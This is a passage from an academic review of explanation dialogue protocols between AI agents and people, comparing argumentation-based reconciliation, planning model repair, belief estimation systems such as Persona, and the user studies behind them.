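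Success would no longer be automatic at move 2. In the outdated-app example, the owner infers that Roomie is connected because the app shows "connected". Roomie answers her first question by citing its expired licence. If she adds this argument to her own, the two defeat each other, and under grounded semantics she can't conclude that Roomie is disconnected. She can conclude this only after she mentions the app and Roomie replies that it is outdated, which undercuts her inference. Success here depends on the later exchange, so a theorem could show what that exchange contributes.

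Such a theorem would have to be conditional. A plausible version is that if the explainer has successfully answered every counterargument the explainee can build, the decision is justified in her updated theory. Proving it would require an update that covers preferences as well as formulas, since the explainer and the explainee may rank the same rules differently.

To guarantee soundness, the designer would first have to choose whether to judge it against the explainer's information, what the parties have said, or everything they both know. Fan and Toni's theorems show how to do this for what the parties have said, and they already cover part of ASPIC+ because ABA is a special case of it. Prakken's framework is another starting point, but it requires that a defeat still hold when either argument is extended with grounds for its premises. Prakken notes that this excludes systems that compare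 arguments by their weakest links, and ASPIC+ allows such comparisons.

Fairness would require changing the moves. At the least, the explainer should be able to offer a second reason when the first is attacked. The designer would also have to consider tactics. *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues*, by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, examines how far agents can influence the outcome through their choice of moves. *Some preliminary steps towards a meta-theory for formal inter-agent dialogues*, by Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge, finds that different classes of protocol can lead to profoundly different outcomes. A soundness proof for one set of moves therefore may not hold if the moves change even modestly.

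### The cost of choosing a move

The theorems assume that each party can always work out which moves are available. *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) studies dialogues in which working this out depends partly on an agent's attitude. A confident agent needs to find only one argument for a statement before asserting it, but a cautious agent has to search all the possibilities for a counterargument before accepting a statement.

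DR-Arg's moves also differ in computational difficulty. KB_R is consistent, so the explainer has an argument for γ exactly when KB_R entails γ, and checking entailment is a standard problem for a satisfiability solver. Refutation is harder because a party may combine its own knowledge base with the other's premises, and the combination may be inconsistent. An inconsistent set entails everything, so the party has to find a consistent part of it that entails ¬γ, which is a problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

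"Understand" is the hardest move to justify. Before making it, a party must establish that it has no new refutation of any premise or claim the other has stated, and the explainee must also have no questions left. In Vasileiou and colleagues' largest simulations, the average computing time for a dialogue came close to their 900-second limit.

Neither a person nor a robot that has to answer within a few seconds can search exhaustively. In practice, both would say "understand" when they haven't found anything to add. The dialogue would still end, probably sooner, and it would still count as successful as long as the explainer found an argument for its decision at move 2. Soundness is more vulnerable, because a single missed counterargument can change which claims are acceptable.

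## Dialogues about plans, and other explanation protocols

Two years before DR-Arg, Dung and Son built a reconciliation dialogue in which a robot suggests corrections to a person's planning model. The person tries them out and reports what happens, and the robot uses her report to choose its next suggestion. Neither party presents arguments, and the robot never sees her model. Dung and Son assume that both parties describe the task in the same vocabulary, communicate perfectly and tell the truth. They also assume that her model approximates the robot's, so every correction moves her model closer to the robot's.

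### Proposals and responses

Dung and Son write a planning model M as a set of facts about the initial state, the goal, the available actions, and each action's preconditions and effects. An explanation ε is a set of edits, add(x) or remove(x), that never adds and removes the same x. Applying it to M gives

M ⊗ ε = (M \ {x | remove(x) ∈ ε}) ∪ {x | add(x) ∈ ε}

In each round, the robot sends a proposal (π, ε), where π is an optimal plan in its own model M_R. The cost of a plan is its number of steps. The person checks the proposal against her model M_E and gives one of four responses:

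- (⊤, ⊤), acceptable: π is optimal in M_E ⊗ ε.
- (⊥, ε′), inapplicable: the edits in ε′ are redundant, because they add something she already has or remove something she doesn't have.
- (∗, ω), not executable: π doesn't work in M_E ⊗ ε. The set ω contains the reasons, such as a precondition that is false at a particular step.
- (π′, ⊤), better plan: π′ also reaches the goal in M_E ⊗ ε, and it is shorter than π.

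The dialogue succeeds if it ends with the first response. The last two resemble counterarguments, since the person either says why the plan fails or offers one that looks better. But she can't challenge the robot's model or ask it to justify an edit. For example, if the robot tells her that stacking a block requires holding it, she can't ask why.

### How each side chooses its message

The person's side runs three checks in a fixed order. It first looks for redundant edits. If there are none, it applies the edits to a copy of M_E and simulates π, recording every action that fails and every goal left unmet at the end. If π works, it computes the shortest plan in the edited copy and sends that plan if it is shorter than π. Otherwise it accepts. Because the edits go into a copy, each new proposal has to repeat any earlier edits the person still needs.

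The robot keeps a queue of proposals it hasn't sent, a record of those it has sent, and a list of edits the person has called redundant. It starts with π and no edits, and always sends the proposal with the fewest edits next. If the queue runs out, the dialogue fails.

If the person responds "inapplicable", the robot queues the same proposal without the redundant edits. If she responds "not executable", the robot looks for the cause. If her model lacks an action, the robot proposes adding it. If her model has a precondition that the robot's lacks, the robot proposes removing that precondition. If both models have the precondition, the robot looks for an earlier action in the plan that makes it true and proposes adding that effect to her model. If it finds none, it corrects the initial state in her model.

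For example, suppose a tower has block a on b and b on c. The robot's plan begins by taking a off b, putting a down and taking b off c. In the person's model, taking a block off another doesn't leave the lower one clear, so the third step fails because b isn't clear. The robot's model also requires b to be clear for this step. The robot searches the earlier steps and finds that taking a off b should have made b clear.

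A response of "better plan" reveals less about M_E. The robot can run π′ in its own model to see where the plan fails, but it can't tell which part of the person's model made the plan look possible. Her model may lack the precondition that π′ violates, give an earlier action an effect it shouldn't have, omit an effect that would have prevented the step, or have the wrong initial state. The robot treats these as candidate edits and queues a new proposal for every non-empty combination of them, so ten candidates can add as many as 1,023 proposals. Dung and Son call this a brute-force strategy and leave a better one to future work.

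They argue that sending small proposals first makes the accepted explanation minimal. They also sketch, but do not fully prove, why the dialogue should end in agreement whenever the robot's problem has a solution. The sketch relies on the claim that each failed proposal leads to at least one larger proposal without redundant edits.

### Agreement with a difference left over

In Dung and Son's main example, block a is on block b, b is on the table, and the goal is to have b on a. The robot's plan π has four steps: unstack(a,b), putdown(a), pickup(b) and stack(b,a). The person's model lacks three preconditions: the robot must be holding a block to stack it, a block must be clear for the robot to pick it up, and x must be on y for the robot to unstack x from y.

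| Round | Robot's proposal | Person's response | Why she gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | π, with no edits | Better plan: stack(b,a) | In her model, stacking b on a requires only that a is clear. |
| 2 | π, adding that stacking requires holding the block | Better plan: pickup(b), stack(b,a) | In her model, the robot can pick up b while a is on top of it. |
| 3 | π, also adding that picking up a block requires it to be clear | Acceptable | Her shortest plan now has four steps too. |

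A run of the algorithm could take longer. After round 1, the robot also has to consider that the person may think the robot is already holding b. If the robot tried to correct that first, she would reply that the edit was redundant.

Her model of the unstack action is still wrong when the dialogue ends. She thinks the robot can unstack a block from another block that it isn't sitting on, but this error doesn't give her a shorter plan for this problem. The robot has no way of knowing that their models still differ.

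It appears in a second problem, where a is on b, b is on c, and the goal is to have c on b. The robot needs six steps. Even with the two corrections, the person finds a four-step plan: unstack(a,c), putdown(a), unstack(c,b), stack(c,b). The first step takes a off c, although a is on b, and leaves c clear in her model. The third takes c off b, although b is on c. The robot detects that the first step is impossible and tells her the missing precondition, which makes the two models identical.

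So agreement about one plan is weak evidence that the person can predict the next one. DR-Arg has the same limitation, because its explainer never volunteers information and success depends only on the decisions the explainee asked about. This limitation keeps the conversation short in both systems, and it does little harm if the person can object again when a later plan looks wrong.

### What the benchmarks show

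Dung and Son tested the system on twelve problems from Blocksworld, Rover and Logistics, a domain about transporting packages. A program played the person in place of human participants. Dung and Son created the person's model by altering the robot's in six ways. They removed one precondition or one effect from every action, removed one precondition and one effect or nearly all preconditions and effects from two actions, deleted actions that the plan uses, or changed the initial state.

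The system found the same explanations as earlier systems that could read both models. The dialogues took between one and seven rounds. This count seems to exclude the opening proposal, since that contains no edits and some dialogues took only one round. The number of rounds had little to do with the size of the explanation. The largest explanation, for a Rover problem with deleted actions, had 41 edits but took only three rounds, probably because restoring an action also restores its preconditions and effects.

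Most of the running time went into planning, since the program playing the person may have to find a new shortest plan in every round. The slowest dialogue took 4,124 seconds, all but 4 of them spent on planning. Dung and Son describe their system as slower than the others, but it was sometimes faster by their own figures. When two actions lacked one precondition and one effect each, the four Rover dialogues took 5 to 30 seconds, compared with 61 to 570 for Chakraborti and colleagues' search. Dung and Son consider such comparisons unfair because their robot starts with less information.

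The experiments show that the robot's search works when the other party answers perfectly. The simulated person always finds the shortest plan in its model and lists every precondition that fails. If someone said only that the plan looks too long, the robot couldn't use the remark, because it isn't one of the four responses.

### Explaining why something can't be done

Sometimes the person needs to know why there is no plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* uses model reconciliation to explain this for systems that combine discrete modes with continuous quantities, such as those that monitor a water level. When a planner finds no plan for such a system, one may still exist, because planning for these systems is undecidable in general.

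The method examines discrete paths that might lead to the goal and uses linear programming to check whether the continuous quantities allow them. If they don't, it looks for an irreducible infeasible set, which is a group of constraints that can't all hold but could if any one of them were dropped. DR-Arg uses the same idea, in the form of minimal unsatisfiable subsets, to find arguments. The agent then updates the person's model with the causes of the failure, but the person can't update the agent's model.

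In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, the updates go both ways. The robot is an arm on a wheelchair, which the user and the software control together. When the arm won't do something, the user asks why, and the robot checks for four kinds of gap between what she expects and what it has on record:

- It doesn't know this kind of object, such as a toy pineapple.
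- It knows the object but hasn't located one, such as a purple mug.
- It has never learned the action, such as cutting an apple.
- It knows the action, but a precondition is unmet. For example, it can't pour from a thermos because it hasn't registered that it is holding one.

If there is no gap, the robot replies that the action is possible. A language model matches the words of the question to the robot's records and turns the result into an answer.

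The user can then accept the answer or contradict it. If she says the microwave is open, the robot overwrites its record and recalculates which actions are possible. If she says there is a mug on the table, it checks the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't help, it adds the mug anyway and asks her to steer the arm towards it to show where it is. She can correct the robot only about the current scene, because teaching it a new skill or a new kind of object often requires expert software.

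Unlike DR-Arg, which can't learn from an objection, this robot accepts whatever the user insists on. That is sensible when she has a better view of the scene than its sensors do. But if she is mistaken about the microwave, her objection replaces a correct record with a wrong one, and the procedure doesn't weigh her claim against other evidence.

The researchers piloted the system on the real robot, giving the commands themselves. They then ran 40 test episodes three times each in simulation. The robot correctly explained missing objects in 100 per cent of runs and unmet preconditions in 79 per cent, and its suggestions for recovery were correct in 78 per cent. A model given only the camera image and general information about the robot did considerably worse on all three tasks. Many of the precondition errors came from unusual names in the robot's database, which lists a kitchen cabinet under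 its IKEA product name. Adding a short dictionary raised the precondition score to 92 per cent.

These scores are averages of two sets of labels, one from a member of the research team and one from the language model that produced the answers. The two sets agreed closely, but neither labeller was independent of the system. The researchers leave a user study to future work, so they don't yet know whether people find the explanations helpful.

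### Four protocols for explanation in general

Other protocols make explanation a conversation but don't check whether a particular decision follows from the person's model. *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015) extends an earlier system by Douglas Walton and lets the parties interrupt an explanation to argue about it. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) derives its rules from 398 real dialogues. *Explanation–Question–Response dialogue* (Castagna, McBurney and Parsons, 2025) makes explanation a contest that the explainer can lose. In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025), several experts explain their reasoning to one another while they look for an answer.

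| Protocol | Who may argue | What carries the arguments | What ends the dialogue | Proof or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Son | Neither party; the robot proposes edits and the person reports problems | Planning models written as logic programs | The person accepts, or the robot runs out of proposals | Outline of a termination proof; simulations |
| Arioua and Croitoru | Both, in a separate dialogue that can follow any explanation | Any logic whose arguments can attack each other | The explainee understands the topic, or the explainer can't explain it | Termination, without the separate arguments |
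| Madumal and colleagues | Both, once the explainer has given an explanation | Ordinary language | An explanation or acknowledgement; an argument can also end with a counterargument | 96 of 101 test dialogues fitted the protocol |
| Castagna and colleagues | Both | Abstract arguments with attacks and preferences | One side has no question, denial or statement left | Sketched proof that the result matches admissibility |
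| Shaheen and colleagues | Every expert | Knowledge bases in first-order logic | In their example, all the experts agree to close | Check against 14 requirements; small-scale user study |

### Asking why, and asking whether

When Roomie's owner asks why the floor is clean, she may want to know how it got clean, or she may doubt that it is clean and want evidence. DR-Arg uses the same query for both cases and answers it with an argument.

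Arioua and Croitoru separate explanation from persuasion. Their dialogue starts from a statement that both parties accept, such as that coal is black. The explainee asks for an explanation, and if she doesn't understand part of it, she can ask for that part to be explained too. If she finds a claim in the explanation implausible, such as that the earth is more than a million years old, the parties can switch to a persuasion dialogue based on Prakken's framework. The explainer then defends the claim with arguments until she concedes or he gives up, and the explanation continues where it stopped.

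Shaheen and colleagues distinguish three requests a speaker can make about a statement p. A speaker who knows that p is true but not why asks for an explanation, one who disagrees with p asks for a justification, and one who doesn't understand a term in p asks for a clarification. DR-Arg has no equivalent of a clarification request, so Roomie's owner can't ask what Roomie means by "quiet mode".

Real conversations support the idea of moving between explanation and argument. Madumal and colleagues analysed interviews by journalists, conversations with chatbots, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and transcripts from the US Supreme Court. They labelled each passage by its function, grouped the labels and built a protocol from the sequences they found. People often interrupted an explanation to argue about it, then returned to the explanation. These arguments occurred regularly in conversations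 between people, except in the Reddit sessions, but hardly ever between people and chatbots. The study dates from 2019, so this difference may be due more to the chatbots of the time than to people's unwillingness to argue with a machine.

In a follow-up study, 14 people played the board game Ticket to Ride on a computer. An agent tracked their opponent's moves and gaze, predicted which railway routes the opponent would build, and explained its predictions in a chat window. Some players did argue with it. One rejected a prediction and named a different city, and the agent agreed. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. In the other five, players overlapped steps that the protocol puts in sequence, such as starting an argument before the agent had answered their question.

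This result is weaker than it sounds because a hidden researcher wrote the agent's messages according to the protocol, so the agent's half of each conversation was bound to fit. The researcher also ended the dialogue if a player made a move that the protocol didn't allow. The study measured only the form of the conversations, not how well the players understood the predictions.

### Second explanations and open questions

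DR-Arg's explainer can answer each question with only one argument, but Arioua and Croitoru's can go back to an earlier question and try again. In the coal example, the explainee understands a detail but still can't make sense of the whole explanation, so the explainer returns to the original question with a different one.

Their protocol also has a public store of everything the explainee has asked about but not yet understood. She adds φ to the store by asking for an explanation of it, and removes φ by saying that she understands it. No explanation may contain anything in the store. This rule would prevent the circular answers that DR-Arg's preference for the shortest argument encourages.

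The dialogue succeeds if the store is empty when it ends. It can end with questions still open, because the explainee may say she understands the main topic while a detail remains in the store. Success is therefore more informative than in DR-Arg, where every finished dialogue succeeds, but it still depends on what she says about her own understanding. Walton's system lets the explainer examine the explainee afterwards. Madumal and colleagues found no separate examination in their transcripts. People acknowledged the explanation, and for most kinds of dialogue the most likely ending was the explanation itself.

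Two of Arioua and Croitoru's rules conflict. Under one, the explainee may ask for a detail to be explained only in reply to her own statement that she hasn't understood it, but the other forbids replying to one's own move. Taken literally, the rules ban every follow-up question, including the one in the coal example. The obvious fix is to make an exception for such requests.

They also prove that the dialogue ends if every statement has finitely many explanations and each explanation is finite. If a statement has k explanations with k parts each, and chains of explanation are at most D steps long, they put the dialogue's maximum length at around k^D moves. That seems too low, because the explainee can ask about each of the k parts of each of the k explanations, which gives k² new questions at every step and around k^(2D) moves in all. They exclude interruptions for argument from both results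 and leave the effect of these interruptions on termination to future work.

### When the explainer can lose

Castagna and colleagues put the burden of proof on the explainer, which opens with an initial explanation and must defend it against everything the explainee asks or denies. In the formal model, a question attacks the argument it is about, and an answer attacks the question. Each of the explainee's turns must end with the initial explanation under an unanswered attack, and each of the explainer's turns must end with that explanation defended again. The first side to run out of questions, denials and statements leaves the dialogue. That side loses if it concedes the other side's last argument and draws if it rejects it.

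In their example, the explainer predicts rain because it is windy and dark clouds are coming. The explainee asks why, since it is actually sunny, and the explainer cites the forecast on Channel 717. The explainee objects that the channel is very unreliable, especially about the weather. The explainer accepts this and loses.

Castagna and colleagues claim that the explainer wins or draws a finished dialogue exactly when its initial explanation belongs to an admissible set of arguments. They note that this equivalence also covers arguments in ASPIC+, because it depends only on Dung's notions of attack and admissibility. But in one direction, their proof sketch shows only that an explainer with an admissible explanation can win or draw by choosing its replies from the right set, not that it always does.

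DR-Arg counts Roomie's nine-move dialogue as successful, but Roomie would lose under Castagna and colleagues' rules because it never answers the owner's last objection. This assumes that each objection attacks only the argument it answers and that the clean floor depends on the finished round. Castagna and colleagues' result is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the decision withstands criticism, while DR-Arg's is closer to what a person needs if they only want to know why Roomie made it.

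Treating questions as attacks can also make a good explanation fail. An explainer that knows a fact but not the reason for it may lose after a single "why?", even though the explainee has given no evidence against the fact.

Castagna and colleagues also claim that every dialogue the explainer wins transfers understanding. They argue that the participants agree beforehand on the state of the world and on the language and logic they use, so they have a common understanding of the topic. But this means they assume most of what they are trying to show. Their assumption also conflicts with the purpose of model reconciliation, which starts from disagreement about the current state and about what actions require and cause. Castagna and colleagues say that user studies should test the protocol, but they don't report one.

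Arioua and Croitoru's separate arguments have a similar weakness. If the explainer wins an argument about a statement, the protocol removes the statement from the store of things the explainee hasn't understood. But the explainee may now believe that the earth is more than a million years old and still not understand what that has to do with the colour of coal.

### Experts who explain to each other

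Shaheen and colleagues designed their protocol for inquiry, where nobody has the answer at the start. In the protocols so far, one party has the explanation and the other wants it. In their constructed example, a psychologist, a general practitioner and a hormone specialist discuss a patient with fatigue, weight gain and dry skin. The psychologist suspects depression. The specialist disagrees and, when the general practitioner asks for a justification, points to the dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease, which suggest an underactive thyroid. The psychologist is persuaded and recommends blood tests.

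When the others want to finish, the psychologist objects that nobody has responded to one of the proposed tests. The specialist argues that the test isn't needed yet, and all three agree to close. A single expert can keep this discussion open, whereas DR-Arg needs only the explainee's consent to end a dialogue, which suits a conversation held for her benefit.

Shaheen and colleagues based the rules on 14 requirements drawn from 14 medical publications about how experts communicate. Twelve of the publications mention transferring knowledge between experts, but only five mention a way to resolve disagreements, and four mention giving every participant the same kinds of moves. The researchers built a web prototype and report that a formative user study, meant to guide further design, confirmed that the game meets medical experts' collaboration needs. The record of who explained or justified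 what can later serve as an explanation for the patient or the doctor in charge.

### Comparing histories and weighing arguments

Dennis and Oren's *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (2022) deals with belief-desire-intention agents, which choose actions based on their beliefs, their desires and the plans they have committed to. According to Shaheen and colleagues, the participants come to understand the system's behaviour by comparing their traces, or records of what happened. If Roomie's owner remembers asking it to clean and its trace contains no such request, the comparison would show where their accounts differ. The rules draw on argument schemes and critical questions rather than on a formal theory of which arguments defeat which. According to Castagna and colleagues, Dennis and Oren establish properties of this particular protocol, not of explanations in general.

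Rago, Li and Toni's argumentative exchanges (2023) suit disagreements that are a matter of degree. Shaheen and colleagues describe them as explanatory dialogues between two agents with quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks. In such a framework, each argument has a starting strength, and other arguments can support or attack it. A gradual semantics then calculates its final strength, so a new argument can weaken a conclusion without overturning it. Rago, Li and Toni also discuss which properties these exchanges should have. Hearing about the finished round could make Roomie's owner somewhat more confident that Roomie had reason to stay in its dock. DR-Arg can't represent that change, because her knowledge base either entails the decision or doesn't.

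## How the agent estimates what the person believes

DR-Arg's explainer always gives the shortest available argument, whoever is asking. If it estimated the explainee's beliefs during the dialogue, it could choose the argument that addresses her disagreement. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, give the example of a student who is reluctant to join a programme for giving up smoking but doesn't say why. The student may expect to become anxious, eat less and lose too much weight, or to eat more and gain too much. An adviser who suspects the first worry can mention that the programme includes free yoga classes to relieve stress, but a student with the second worry would probably need a different answer.

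### Listing what the other party might believe

Researchers who study persuasion dialogues call such an estimate an opponent model. *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues* (Black and Hunter, 2015) examines a simple model that lists the sets of beliefs the other party might hold. The persuader asserts one belief at a time, and the responder adds it to their own beliefs and honestly reports whether they now accept the topic. The persuader adds each assertion to every set on the list. If the responder remains unconvinced, a "smart" persuader also crosses off every set that would have convinced them. It gives up when no remaining set offers a chance of success.

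This avoids pointless arguing, but it can fail if the initial list is wrong. In an example adapted from Black and Hunter, the responder accepts the topic only if their beliefs are exactly {a, b, c} or {b, c, d}. The persuader thinks the responder holds {a, b} or {a, c}, but the responder holds only b.

1. The persuader asserts b, so the list becomes {a, b} and {a, b, c}. The responder isn't convinced, so the persuader crosses off {a, b, c}.
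2. The persuader asserts c, which turns the remaining set into {a, b, c}. The responder still isn't convinced, so the persuader crosses this set off too and gives up.

If the agent had gone on to assert *a*, it would have succeeded. Black and Hunter show that if the responder's real beliefs are on the list at the start, they will always stay on it.

A persuader could base its starting model on experience. *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues* (Hadjinikolis et al., 2013) uses an agent's experience to add information likely to be related to what the model already contains. Calculating these likelihoods exactly takes exponential time, so the paper estimates them by random sampling. An explainer without such experience can start by treating every combination of beliefs as possible, then adjust the probabilities as the person responds.

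### A probability for every possible view

Persona, the system presented in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, takes this approach, using the same kind of deductive arguments as DR-Arg. Each way of assigning true or false to the basic statements represents one complete view that the person might hold, so n statements give 2ⁿ possible views. Persona starts by giving every view the same probability. It estimates the probability that the person accepts an argument A, written P(A), by adding up the probabilities of the views in which all of A's premises are true.

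After either party presents an argument A, Persona updates the probability of each view m using p(A), the probability that the person gives to A:

- If all of A's premises are true in m, P′(m) = p(A) · P(m) / P(A).
- Otherwise, P′(m) = (1 − p(A)) · P(m) / (1 − P(A)).

The views that agree with A now have a total probability of p(A), and the others have a total of 1 − p(A). Within each group, the views keep their old proportions. Philosophers call this rule Jeffrey conditioning. It can represent someone who is partly convinced, whereas DR-Arg's update adds the explainer's premises to KB_E.

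### From stated confidence to probability

To find p(A) for one of the agent's arguments, Persona asks the person to rate their confidence in it, σ(A), on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't take this rating at face value. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Persona assumes that confidence ratings are distorted in a similar way:

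- If p > 0.5, σ = s + (1 − s)(2p − 1)^r.
- If p ≤ 0.5, σ = s − s(1 − 2p)^r.

The parameter s, between 0 and 1, is the confidence the person states when p is 0.5. The parameter r, which is at least 1, controls how strongly the ratings are distorted. With s = 0.5 and r = 1, the rating equals the probability. With s = 0.5 and a larger r, ratings lie closer to the middle of the scale than the probabilities they stand for. Persona works backwards from the rating:

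- If σ > s, p = ½ + ½((σ − s)/(1 − s))^(1/r).
- If σ ≤ s, p = ½ − ½((s − σ)/s)^(1/r).

Prospect theory loosely justifies using this function. In its classic experiments, people chose between gambles with known probabilities, so researchers could measure how people distorted them. There is no known probability that a person accepts an argument, so Persona has to fit s and r to the person's other answers. The best reason to use the function would be that it improves predictions.

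*Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) describes an earlier version that used ratings of trust instead of confidence and converted them to probabilities with a standard function that has a single parameter, γ. This could give odd results, such as turning "average trust", scored as 0.5, into a probability of 0.80 when γ = 0.5. Persona's function leaves a rating of 0.5 unchanged if s is 0.5.

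### One argument and one objection

Persona's published example has three statements, a, b and c, and therefore eight possible views. The letters have no meaning in the original, but suppose an assistant recommends a venue for a company event. Let a mean that the venue is suitable, b that it has room for everyone, and c that it fits the budget.

The assistant argues ⟨{b, b→a}, a⟩: there is room for everyone, and a venue with enough room is suitable. The person states a confidence of 0.6. With s = 0.5 and r = 1.5, this gives

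p = ½ + ½(0.1/0.5)^(1/1.5) ≈ 0.67.

Both premises are true in the two views where a and b are true, so these two share a probability of 0.67 and the other six share 0.33. The person then objects that the venue doesn't fit the budget and that a venue that doesn't fit is unsuitable, written as ⟨{¬c, ¬c→¬a}, ¬a⟩. They give this argument a probability of 0.9.

| Views | Probability of each at the start | After the assistant's argument | After the person's objection |
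|---|---|---|---|
| a and b true (2 views) | 0.125 | 0.335 | 0.038 |
| a and c false (2 views) | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.45 |
| The other 4 views | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.006 |

The assistant adds up the relevant views to estimate what the person believes. Its estimated probability that the person finds the venue suitable rises from 0.50 to 0.78, then drops to 0.09. Its estimated probability that they think the venue fits the budget ends at about 0.06, so if the assistant can show that the venue is affordable, it should do that next.

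The agent has learned less about whether the person thinks there is enough room. Its estimate of that belief rises to 0.78 and falls back to 0.53, although the person said nothing more about room. Someone who rejects *a* must reject either *b* or *b→a*, and the update doesn't identify which. Tang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that a single rating for a whole argument doesn't show which part the person doubts.

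### The venue study

The researchers tested Persona on conversations between people and an assistant called Blitzcrank about a fictional venue, Luminara Gardens. They recruited 200 participants and kept the data from 184 after checking for attention and coherence. Each participant completed four or five rounds. In each round, Blitzcrank presented an argument and the participant rated their confidence in it on a five-point scale from 0.1 to 0.9. The participant then chose one of three scripted counterarguments, each with a confidence level, and ranked four perspectives on the venue.

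For each participant, the researchers tried 72 combinations of s and r and chose the one whose rankings best matched the participant's own rankings so far. They used that combination to predict the participant's ranking in the next round. Predictions for round 4 were significantly better when s and r were chosen using three rounds of rankings rather than one or two.

The comparison included two methods based on *Modelling the Persuadee in Asymmetric Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hunter, 2015). In that paper, the system makes every argument in the dialogue, including replies to arguments the user probably believes, and chooses them using a model of the user. As adapted for the venue study, the first method moves all the probability to views that agree with the latest argument. The second also takes into account which arguments attack each other.

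The table shows how often each method's ranking had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the participant's. When there were no ties, the two rankings of four perspectives had to be identical or differ only by a swap of two adjacent perspectives. Only 4 of the 24 possible rankings are this close, so random guessing would succeed about 17 per cent of the time.

| Method | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
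|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 37.5% | 39.1% | 40.8% | 46.7% |
| Same s and r for everyone | 35.3% | 35.9% | 33.7% | 45.1% |
| No weighting function | 32.6% | 35.3% | 38.0% | 45.1% |
| First method based on Hunter | 26.1% | 25.0% | 24.5% | 33.7% |
| Second method based on Hunter | 24.5% | 26.6% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Persona's rankings were significantly better than those of both Hunter-based methods in every round (p ≤ 0.006). Neither of those methods uses the confidence ratings, but the version of Persona without the weighting function does, and it also beat both in every round. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from asking people how confident they are and updating gradually. Personalised weighting adds another 2 to 5 percentage points in the table, but by round 5 its advantage over the simpler versions was no longer significant. Even then, the correlation between Persona's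 ranking and the participant's was below −0.25 for about 14 per cent of people, which means Persona's ranking was closer to the reverse of theirs.

A second test used some participants' final rankings of four arguments from the dialogue. Persona clearly outperformed a method based on Hunter's 2016 work (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹). As implemented for the study, that method gives each of the agent's arguments a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, so it can't make finer distinctions between them. Persona did not significantly outperform a version of itself without the weighting function (p = 0.57).

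The 2024 study had a similar design, with usable data from 143 participants and up to three rounds. Tang and colleagues report that 55 per cent of the correlations were at least 0.75, compared with 46 to 50 per cent for three simpler methods. They caution that the work is at an early stage and covers only one topic.

In both studies, participants' trust or confidence in the assistant's arguments rose from round to round. The researchers applied the methods to the recorded dialogues afterwards, so this rise isn't evidence that the estimates help. Participants in the later study rated their satisfaction 3.12 out of 5 on average, barely above the middle of the scale, although the paper describes satisfaction as high.

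### What the agent still has to know and ask

Persona can start without information about the person's beliefs, but it needs a vocabulary that both parties share. If none of the basic statements mentions parking, no probability distribution over them can show that the person is worried about parking.

Each additional statement doubles the number of possible views, so 30 statements give more than a billion. Hadoux and colleagues face the same problem with sets of arguments and avoid it by storing one number for each argument. This is much faster, but it loses information about which beliefs go together.

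To fit the parameters s and r, Persona needed about 0.6 seconds per participant for each combination of values, so trying all 72 combinations would take roughly 43 seconds. The researchers consider Persona fast enough for real-time use, but an agent would probably have to run this search while the person was reading or typing.

The demands on the person may be a bigger obstacle. Participants had to rank the four perspectives after every round, and these rankings already give the agent much of what it is trying to estimate. In practice, it would make sense to fit s and r on earlier users and apply the same values to everyone. In the venue study, using shared values lowered the share of close matches by only 2 to 7 percentage points.

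Using Persona with DR-Arg would also require changing the question put to the person. Persona's question measures how confident she is that an argument is true, but KB_E contains what she thinks the explainer knows. To estimate KB_E, Roomie would have to ask its owner how likely she thinks Roomie is to hold each premise. A separate estimate of her own beliefs could help Roomie anticipate her objections.

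### Choosing arguments in a live dialogue

No published study appears to have used Persona's estimates to choose arguments during a conversation. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* leaves this to future work and describes the aim as generating more persuasive arguments, which is the goal of persuasion rather than dialectical reconciliation.

Other systems have used a model of the person in live persuasion. Hadoux and colleagues built a chatbot that argued with people in Britain about university tuition fees of £9,000 a year. Participants chose their counterarguments from a menu. Before choosing a reply, the chatbot simulated 1,000 continuations of the dialogue. It favoured replies likely to change the participant's mind and address their concerns, such as education or student well-being. In its model, a person's belief in an argument falls when someone attacks the argument and partly recovers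 if someone answers the attack. In one example, belief drops from 0.8 to 0.32 and then recovers to 0.71.

This model's starting beliefs came from other people's answers, and the chatbot predicted each participant's concerns from a questionnaire about personality and background. It therefore had less information about the individual's beliefs than Persona would after a few rounds. Participants gave their opinion of the fees on a scale from −3 to 3 before and after the dialogue. The average change was 0.162 among the 126 people who talked to this chatbot and 0.139 among the 119 who talked to a version that picked applicable replies at random.

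Only the first change was statistically significant, which Hadoux and colleagues take as support for tailoring, though they call the results modest. But a significant change in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. In dialogues where the chatbot answered every objection, the random version produced the larger average change, 0.203 against 0.165. Under Dung's semantics, the chatbot would win all of those dialogues, yet most participants barely changed their minds, so an agent can't infer a person's beliefs from the arguments alone.

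An agent that chooses arguments based on an estimate of a person's beliefs must also decide how far to trust that estimate. Hadoux and Hunter (2017), in *Strategic Sequences of Arguments for Persuasion Using Decision Trees*, compare rules for choosing moves when the model of the user may be inaccurate. The problem remains in newer systems based on language models. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) assigns a probability to each of a person's beliefs over several turns. In *ARGUS* (2026), a language model writes out the audience's beliefs and values before it drafts an argument. The paper warns that this description is plausible but not verified, and leaves comparing the simulated changes of opinion with those of real people to future work.

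## How dialogue compares with a one-shot explanation

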